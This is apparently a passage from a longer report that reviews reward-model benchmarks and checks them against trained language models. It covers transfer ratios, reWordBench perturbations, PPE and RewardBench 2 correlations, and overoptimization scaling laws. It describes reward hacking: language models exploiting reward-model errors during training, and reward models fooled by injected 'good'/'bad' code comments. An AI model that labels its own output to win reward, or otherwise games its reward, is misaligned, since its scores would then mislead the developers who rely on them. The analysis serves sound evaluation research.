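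Liu and colleagues also used several reward models to train language models, which is closer to real use. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B (2024), cleaned data | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B (2024), cleaned data | 34.4 | 49.0 |
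| V2 Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B, 26M | 40.9 | 52.3 |

These results contradict the competition ranking, in which the original version of the 27B model came first and the 26M version last. I would trust the training results more on this point if an outside team had produced them. The developers took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data, and they report no error estimates. Still, the improvement appears with two language models, and the 26M version beats a smaller Qwen model from the same series both times.

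In a separate test on unpublished pairs, the 26M version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the Qwen3 4B model and 74.3% for GPT-4o. But Skywork built that test as well, and its annotators may have followed the same guidelines as those who checked the training data.

### How much of each model's gain carried over

The 2024 Skywork 8B model trained on the original data is a useful baseline because both RMGAP and Wang's test include it. It averaged 69.7 on the six benchmarks older than RewardBench 2. The table gives each V2 model's gain over this baseline on those benchmarks, followed by the transfer ratios. For Wang's test, the ratio compares the gains on the same JudgeBench questions with and without the instruction.

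| | V2 Llama 8B, 40M | V2 Llama 8B, 26M | V2 Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on six older benchmarks, in points | 19.3 | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Transfer ratio, RewardBench 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Transfer ratio, Wang's test | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Transfer ratio, RMGAP | not tested | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For the 26M version, RewardBench 2 supports about two thirds of the gain. The rest isn't necessarily inflation, since RewardBench 2 covers different abilities and mostly requires picking the best of four answers. Wang's test supports the whole gain on one type of question, but it only tests whether the model had learned JudgeBench's template. RMGAP supports a fifth of the gain, which suggests that most of the improvement wasn't in matching an answer's style to the user. The competition doesn't provide a comparable ratio, because its agreement rates depend on which other models take part.

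The 40M version's further lead over the 26M version, an average of 2.8 points, has the least support. Skywork measured a 2.4-point lead on RewardBench 2, but the 40M version scored lower than the 26M version in Wang's test, and neither RMGAP nor the competition included the 40M version.

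## Reward models tested with altered wording and untested content

Wang's deleted instruction and the RMGAP prompts each tested a few reward models on one kind of question. Other researchers have altered the wording of public benchmark questions more widely (style audit items) or tested judgments that the benchmarks leave out (content audit items). If a model loses points when only a recurring surface feature changes, part of its score came from that feature, which is coaching. If it does badly on something the benchmark never tested, the benchmark is narrow, but the model's score may still fairly measure what the benchmark covers.

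### Twenty-eight changes to RewardBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench questions in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation, or quoting the good answer above the prompt and telling the model to ignore it. Ten imitate noise in real text, including typos, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, and letters replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety prompts. The researchers tested seven scalar models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

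The table gives, for three of the models, the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly before and after a change. The starting scores differ because each change applies to different questions. Skywork-Critic is a generative model.

| Change | Skywork 8B (2024), cleaned data | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Good answer quoted above the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
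| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Comment "bad" in both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Comment "bad" in the right program, "good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |

Many of these drops are poor evidence of inflated scores. Programs treat look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "е" and a Latin "e", as different characters, so swapping them makes the text partly unreadable to a model. Harder questions lower scores even when the original scores weren't inflated. Being fooled by misleading comments is a serious flaw for training, because a language model could earn rewards by labeling its own code "good". But the researchers added those comments themselves, so this flaw did not raise any model's RewardBench score.

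Two of the ten models also have suspiciously low starting scores. Skywork's 27B model scored 94.3 on the RewardBench leaderboard but only 79% here before any change. RewardBench weights its sections differently, but that can't explain the whole gap. Code makes up a third of the pairs and an eighth of the leaderboard score, so a model that scored 94.3 would have ranked about 85% of the pairs correctly even if all its errors were in code. QRM-Llama3.1-8B starts at 71% and improves after 15 of the 28 changes. It gains about 13 points when the text ends in repeated phrases such as "and true is true". Something in the setup probably lowered both models' starting scores, so it is safer to leave them out.

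Wu and colleagues also report that the best scalar model on the original questions lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Four of the seven scalar models started within about a point of each other, which weakens this result as evidence against the RewardBench ranking.

### A format that gave away the answer

Swapping the answer formats differs from the other alterations because it exposes a cue in RewardBench itself. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would score 100% on these pairs. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, seven of the eight models with credible starting scores lost between 5 and 23 points. Only InternLM2 20B was unaffected.

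The 23-point drop for Skywork's 8B model overstates how much the cue helped, because after the swap the wrong answer is the one in the box. If the cue hurts as much after the swap as it helped before, the model's accuracy without the cue would be about halfway between 95% and 73%, or 84%. The cue would then account for about 11 points of its mathematics score. Mathematics counts for an eighth of the overall score, so the cue would inflate the overall score by about 1.4 points. For comparison, the five best earlier scalar models in Skywork's comparison differ by only 2 points. Testing the model with both answers in a box would measure the effect directly.

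This counts as coaching in the sense used here, even if developers did not intend it. Written solutions to competition problems usually box the final answer, so a reward model could learn from ordinary mathematics data that boxed answers tend to be right.

### Paraphrases of an old test and a new one

Paraphrasing seems a fairer test than swapping in look-alike letters, since it leaves the task almost unchanged. Skywork's 8B model scored 16 points lower on RewardBench after paraphrasing. But some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which the researchers checked only on a small scale. The model may also be sensitive to rewording on any test, even one it has never seen. Paraphrasing both RewardBench and a set of fresh pairs could distinguish this sensitivity from inflation. A larger drop on RewardBench would suggest that models had fitted its published wording.

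*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second half of that comparison. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about art, lifestyle and society. In each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet a particular user's wishes and the other to avoid meeting them, and human raters gave both high marks for general quality. The researchers then had Qwen2.5 32B paraphrase every answer and retested six scalar reward models, whose accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points.

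Paraphrasing lowered InternLM2 20B's score by 8 points on RewardBench but raised it by 0.3 points on the new benchmark. The model's original score on the new benchmark was only 59.7%, however, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing and left less room for a drop. If paraphrasing turned 21% of the model's judgments into coin flips, a score of 88% would fall to 80%, as on RewardBench, but a score of 59.7% would fall only to 57.7%. The 0.3-point gain should therefore be compared with an expected loss of 2 points, not 8. This is mild evidence that the RewardBench score depends on the published wording, though Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts and used a different language model to do so.

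The check has other weaknesses. InternLM2 20B averages 65.9% in the main results of Ma and colleagues but 59.7% in the paraphrase check, and the averages of two other models also differ by at least 5 points. These differences are larger than any effect of paraphrasing. Style also partly indicated which answer was preferred, since a simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer between 61% and 65% of the time, about as often as several of the reward models.

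### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording by training them to give an answer and its paraphrase similar rewards. If s is the human rating of an answer, r the model's reward for it and r′ the reward for its paraphrase, the training penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = (r - s)^2 + 10\,(r - r')^2$$

Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model gives it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.5. The first term, for the error against the human rating, is 0.04, and the second, for the gap between the two rewards, is 0.90, so training mostly pushes the two rewards together. This training also helped with changes very unlike paraphrases. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average drop in accuracy across all the changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7.

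The remedy lowered the model's score on all four sections of the original RewardBench. With the sections weighted equally, the score fell from 83.9 to 80.2, while accuracy on the altered questions rose from 68.4 to 70.6. A developer choosing between the two models by RewardBench score would have rejected the more robust one, which also seems to have worked better in use. The researchers used both models to pick the best of 64 answers, and separately to choose answers for training a language model. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, rated the more robust model's results better in up to 59% of comparisons. It had also written the training paraphrases, however, so a judge from another model family would have been more convincing.

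Researchers have since used these changes to compare training methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, reproduces them to compare its own method, Crome, with two others on several base models. Once good results on altered questions help promote a method, those questions are no longer an audit test. Researchers would then need new alterations to check whether models had merely learned to handle the old ones.

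### Votes on everyday requests

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested seven reward models on matters of taste. Their benchmark, DailyBench, contains 522 requests for things like creative writing, but they measured the models' accuracy on separate votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They kept votes on creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy, and reserved about 1,800 comparisons for testing.

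The seven models score between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and between 60.0% and 68.7% on the votes. Skywork's 8B model from 2024 leads Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, from the Allen Institute for AI, by 12.8 points on RewardBench 2, but on the votes they score 62.1% and 62.3% respectively.

Part of the narrowing comes from the format. In most of RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%, while each vote compares two answers. If the rewards for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, scores of 59.0% and 84.1% with four answers correspond to about 79% and 93% with two.

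Disagreement between people narrows the range further. Suppose most people would prefer one of the two answers. A reward model picks that answer with probability a, and a single voter picks it with probability q. If their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q) = 0.5 + (2q-1)(a-0.5)$$

With q = 0.75, every model's score ends up half as far from 50% as it would be with perfect voters.

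Jia and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed on 70 to 80% of labels, and treat this as a ceiling for reward models. The ceiling could be higher. If two people each pick the majority's favorite 85% of the time, they agree with each other in 0.85² + 0.15² = 75% of cases, but a model that always picks the majority's favorite would agree with each of them 85% of the time. The table shows the results to expect under either ceiling for the models with the lowest and highest RewardBench 2 scores.

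| | Lowest on RewardBench 2 | Highest on RewardBench 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 59.0 | 84.1 | 25.1 |
| Equivalent on pairs | 79 | 93 | 14 |
| Expected on votes, q = 0.85 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Expected on votes, q = 0.75 | 64 | 72 | 7 |
| Measured on votes | 62.3 | 68.7 | 6.4 |

The measured range is almost as wide as the calculation predicts for q = 0.75, so it is not evidence that RewardBench 2 scores are inflated. However, the leading model scores below the predicted 72 to 80%. Either it judges taste less well than correctness, or these votes are noisier than the labels in the cited studies. The second explanation seems plausible, because two outside annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92% of the 50 comparisons they checked.

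The tie between the Skywork and Tülu models is harder to explain. By the same calculation, Skywork's model should lead by about 4 to 5.5 points on the votes, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.7 points. For this pair, RewardBench 2 seems to give credit for an ability that matters little to the voters.

The 26M version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did better, leading the 2024 model by 12.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.6 on LMArena's votes. That is a transfer ratio of 0.54, which is higher than the calculation predicts. But the votes are public, so they could have been among the 40 or more public sources of Skywork's training data.

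Much of the models' difficulty with questions of taste comes from lacking information about the user. On Personalized RewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% when it saw only the question and the answers, and between 98% and 99% when it also saw the user's criteria and profile. Gemini had written the answers to fit or violate those criteria, which makes the higher scores easier to achieve. Still, a reward model can't know whether an unknown user prefers a short answer or a long one, however good its judgment is.

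### Stereotypes and RewardBench scores

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares 24 models' RewardBench scores, which range from 47.8 to 95.0, with their results on tests of social judgment. One of these tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table gives rank correlations, first for all 24 models and then for the 13 dedicated reward models. The other 11 are chat models that developers trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

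| Correlation of RewardBench score with | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The overall correlation of 0.14 is very uncertain. With 24 models, its 95% interval is about −0.3 to 0.5, and the correlation rises to 0.74 without the chat models. The main evidence that better reward models aren't less biased is therefore the gender result. Twelve of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred the gender stereotype, and none preferred the opposite.

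Averages can hide such preferences. Skywork's 8B model from 2024 chose the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 36% of pairs about gender, 42% about professions, 57% about race and 60% about religion. Its overall rate was 49%, which looks neutral.

Even the positive correlations don't show that improving a RewardBench score reduces bias. Reward models built on the same base-model family tend to resemble each other, and the correlations for race and religion disappear within families. Developers who switched to a newer base model may have gained both a higher score and fewer racial stereotypes from the switch alone.

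None of this is evidence of coaching. RewardBench hardly covers stereotypes, so its score is a poor measure of fairness. If models had become more biased while developers worked on their RewardBench scores, that would be evidence of reallocation, but a comparison of finished models can't show whether this happened.

The study also shows that an audit's prompt can cause a model to fail. In a test of everyday moral judgment, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B preferred the acceptable action in only 39% of pairs. That rose to 99.6% after the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. The model could make the judgment but had not been asked for it clearly. Auditors should therefore try more than one way of presenting a task before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

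### When to use a person's memories

The presentation also mattered in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the 26M version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did no better than always picking the answer without memories, though the margin of error of about 6 points means it may have been slightly better or worse. Removing the stored memories from its input raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 58.8% and reversed its bias. It had strongly favored answers that used memories, but now chose them in only 19.6% of cases, much less often than people did. Perhaps the model favors answers that use whatever is in the prompt.

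Inconsistent users can't fully explain the low score. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 repeated comparisons (74%) where they had first expressed a strong preference. By the same reasoning as for the LMArena votes, each choice would match a stable preference about 85% of the time, well above 53%. The researchers also trained a small model on other participants' choices, using 12 features such as length, number of headings and whether the memories were relevant. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices.

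Ordinary reward benchmarks contain no stored memories, so this failure also shows that the benchmarks are narrow. It matters to a developer whose chatbot remembers its users, but it is no reason to trust the same model less when it judges answers to mathematics questions.

### Judging safety research proposals

General language models can also struggle with unfamiliar content. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark keeps only the judgments they were strongly confident in. Human researchers would match an estimated 77% of these labels, while Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, matched 60%.

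With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error around a guessing score of 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} = 0.10$$

A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored at the upper edge of that range, which is only weak evidence that it judges proposals better than chance. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and human researchers is better established because it is more than three standard errors, though the human figure is an estimate.

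The researchers and models may both have had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 used very few tokens and couldn't search the web.

These results are only indirect evidence about reward models. TASTE uses general models that are prompted to choose between research proposals and have not been trained on such comparisons. These models also have no earlier public score for this ability, so there is no gain that could have been inflated. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research will require models to judge ideas that are hard to verify. A reward model trained on such judgments might do better, as the small model in the memory study did, but 92 pairs are too few to both train and test one.

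## RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations checked against trained models

Developers usually want a reward model so they can improve a language model, so the strictest audit is to train a language model with each reward model, or use each one to choose among a language model's answers, and measure the result. Researchers have checked RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations this way, and how well the benchmarks predicted the results depends heavily on how the rewards are used.

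### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this audit with human judges. They also built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to predict the audit's outcome without training a model.

The Preference part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people, who compared answers from 20 leading chatbots on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The Correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five public tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. For each prompt, one language model wrote all 32 answers, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing the style of a stronger chatbot. Software checked which answers were right.

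For the audit, Frick and colleagues picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the researchers labeled the reward model's highest-scoring answer "chosen" and an answer from a randomly drawn rank "rejected". They then trained nine copies of Llama, one per reward model, on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on answers from the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

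| Reward model used in training | PPE Correctness, pairs | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B (2024), original data | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B (2024), original data | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63 | 1173 |
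| Nemotron-4 340B | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best of the trained models scored 44 points above the worst, which means people would prefer it to that one about 56% of the time.

Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores for the language models trained with them. Skywork's 8B and 27B models, for example, beat ArmoRM on RewardBench by 2.1 and 3.4 points, but the language models trained with them scored 13 and 16 points lower on Arena than the one trained with ArmoRM. This may be partly because all nine had high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation for the benchmark to explain. But a developer choosing from the top of a leaderboard faces the same problem.

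Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues also checked whether each reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the right overall order, but this had almost no relation to the outcome. A reward model can get the order right while misjudging many individual pairs, and DPO trains on individual pairs. The highest correlation, 0.80, was with each reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

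The PPE paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the trained models' results. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. The paper also compares 49 combinations of metric and prompt category on the human votes alone. If all 49 were useless and unrelated to each other, the best would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 by luck. The real combinations overlap a lot, so the bias from picking the best one is smaller, but it is the same bias that comes from reporting the best of many checkpoints. The Correctness column in the table has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores, or 0.33 without Athene 70B.

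PPE's human votes also have a built-in advantage because they came from the same website where people later judged the trained models. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations with the human votes weakened slightly, while those with Correctness stayed the same. Four of the PPE researchers had also helped develop Athene, whose reward models came first and second. Blind voting keeps that conflict of interest from affecting the Arena scores, but it could still have affected which metrics the researchers chose to emphasize.

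### Why scores fell by 20 points on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 items in six subsets, and the overall score is the plain average of the six subset scores, so each of the 102 Ties items counts almost five times as much as a Focus item. Most of the prompts are new, and the researchers confirmed that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests. The last column gives the scores of Skywork's 8B model from 2024, trained on the cleaned data.

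| Subset | Items | What the reward model must do | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Find the answer without factual errors | 69.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 40.6 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 60.1 |
| Safety | 450 | Find the answer that rightly declines a request | 94.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Find the answer that stays on the question | 94.1 |
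| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones | 71.7 |

Each RewardBench 2 item has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties subset, where questions like "Name a color of the rainbow" have several correct answers. A reward model loses credit on that question if it strongly prefers red to green. For the instruction-following items, RewardBench 2 takes all four answers from the same language model, because otherwise a reward model would have to weigh a good answer that broke the rule against a poor one that obeyed it.

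Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The Skywork model fell from 93.1 to 71.7. Part of the fall comes from the four-answer format, which lowers the score from random guessing from 50% to 25%. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for the LMArena votes, a model that gets 93.1% of pairs right will pick the right answer out of four about 84% of the time, so the format would explain about 9 of the 21 points. If the model instead either knows the answer or guesses at random, it should score about 90%, and the format would explain only 3 or 4 points.

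The remaining 12 to 18 points could come from harder questions or from inflation of the old score. The ImageNet rebuild showed that a new test can easily turn out harder by accident, and here the researchers made it harder on purpose. The subset scores suggest that new content explains most of the difference. The Skywork model scores 94 on Safety and Focus, which update parts of the original RewardBench, and does worst on following precise instructions, which the original hardly covered.

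Mathematics may be an exception. A score of 60.1% when choosing among four answers corresponds to about 80% on pairs, while the same model got 95% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs right. The boxed-answer cue in those pairs added perhaps 11 points. Coaching could therefore explain much of the drop, though the new questions are also different.

Malik and colleagues suspect some tuning to the original RewardBench too, because its scores agree less closely with RewardBench 2 scores for other developers' models than for the researchers' own. But the researchers' models share a training recipe, and they deliberately trained some of them on reversed preferences. Both would make the scores agree more closely even if nobody had tuned anything.

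### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning disagree

To test RewardBench 2 as a predictor, Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question in seven public tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test score of its selected answers was 0.87. The researchers also tried stronger language models, but these got so many answers right that it mattered less which one the reward model selected. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when the choice of answer makes a real difference to the test score.

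They also trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO, the language model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, so its answers can drift far from those it started with. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the 17 runs.

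| Reward model built on | Reward model's training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

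The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score improved the language model by only 0.4 points in PPO, although it was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from Llama 3.1 8B, as Tulu does, so even a difference in later training was enough to cause the poor result. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than the others.

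Nine reward models matched the language model in both respects. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear relation to the benchmark scores. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result is 0.72. Without the three lowest-scoring reward models it is −0.72, because the mismatched ones have high benchmark scores. For best-of-16, however, the correlation across the same 14 reward models is 0.66. In this experiment, RewardBench 2 scores were useful for ruling out reward models too poor to use in PPO, but not for choosing the best of the decent ones.

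The PPO scores may hide some differences, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model. A run that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. But the gains clearly depended on the rewards, unlike some of Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500. A reward model that scored 21.9, worse than guessing, left the language model at 54.2, where it had started.

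It is unclear how far the need for a match extends beyond PPO. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2 7B, from an unrelated model family, gave one of the best results, while Skywork's 8B model, from Llama's own family, gave no improvement. That experiment used DPO to compare only answers the original Llama had written, so in that respect it is closer to best-of-n than to PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

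### Overoptimization

A language model in training finds answers that earn high rewards, including some that are rewarded by mistake. Beyond some point, its rewards keep rising while its real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and used the large model's score to track true quality.

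In best-of-n sampling, true quality followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. Quality then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and quality has fallen to 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to higher true quality, and larger language models did not overoptimize more than small ones.

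Random error in the rewards explains only part of this. If a reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the share of a high reward that is real equals

$$\text{real share} = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

This is the formula used earlier to shrink a state's measured NAEP change toward the average. It predicts that a high-scoring answer's quality will fall short of its reward, but that expected quality will still rise as the reward rises. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from other errors, such as flaws that become common only among the highest-scoring answers.

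If noise were the only problem, pairwise accuracy would reveal everything a developer needed to know. For random pairs of answers, the bell-curve assumption gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{real share}}$$

When a reward model is 75% accurate, half of a high reward reflects real quality, and this rises to about nine tenths at 90% accuracy. This implies that two reward models with the same accuracy should be equally useful.

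Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that they often are not. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{true gain from training with the imperfect reward model}}{\text{true gain from training with the true standard}}$$

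If training with the true standard would raise quality by 2.0 and training with the imperfect reward model raises it by 1.2, the share of the possible gain achieved is 0.6.

Accuracy on RewardBench's questions had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could keep quite different shares. Choosing the most accurate reward model for PPO worked about as well as always getting the second best of the nine. Accuracy on one subject was also a poor predictor of PPO results in that subject. PPO results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy in mathematics, compared with 0.31 with accuracy on safety questions. For best-of-n, accuracy in mathematics did predict results in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.61.

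Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed. Commercial and open reward models also differ in base model, data and biases, so their accuracy probably predicts less about the performance of models trained with them. The negative relationship between RewardBench and the Arena scores is consistent with this.

### Which benchmark designs predict overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked how to build a benchmark that does better. They chose mathematics, where software can check the true quality of an answer, and compared 14 existing reward models. For each, they drew a curve f of true quality as the reward model chose from more and more answers, up to 1,024 per question, and a curve g of the quality its rewards predicted. The degree of overoptimization is the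 area between the curves divided by the area under f:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f - g|\,dx}{\int f\,dx}$$

They then tried 16 ways of building a test from the same 500 problems. The table lists five of them with their r², the share of the variation in γ that the test scores account for.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before chat training, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
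| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before chat training | 0.18 |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer, as in RM-Bench | 0.41 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench's design makes it almost useless for assessing overoptimization in mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. The boxed answers would have made this even easier. A benchmark also benefits much less from three versions of one answer in different styles than from three answers by different models, probably because language models in training make many kinds of mistakes.

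Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. The designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. The warning is sensible, but with 14 reward models a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The close relationship they found between γ and best-of-64 results on the same 500 problems is partly automatic, since γ comes from best-of-n sampling on those problems.

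The design lessons also applied to code and safety to some extent. Scores on new tests with three right and three wrong answers from different models correlated positively with best-of-16 results in both areas. RM-Bench's safety scores correlated strongly but negatively with best-of-16 results. However, the comparison covered only nine reward models, and a language model judged the safety results.

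### Right answers with wrong steps

A language model's better performance can still be misleading evidence about a reward model. For example, process reward models score each step of a solution so that training can discourage bad reasoning as well as wrong answers. But developers have usually evaluated them by best-of-n, which checks only whether the chosen solution's final answer is right.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models at Alibaba on three kinds of step labels. People wrote the first set, and a language model judged the steps for the second. For the third, a language model continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right final answer. This method is cheap, but a strong language model can recover from a bad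 step, which then gets labeled correct.

The researchers tested the results using best-of-8 on seven mathematics and science tests, and also on ProcessBench. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

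| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the methods in opposite orders. The best-of-8 order is weak evidence, because one of its seven tests accounts for about two thirds of the 1-point gap between the top and bottom rows. All three models also did worse than taking the most common final answer among the eight, which scored 66.2. But the 16-point gap on ProcessBench is large, and it does not show up in the best-of-8 scores.

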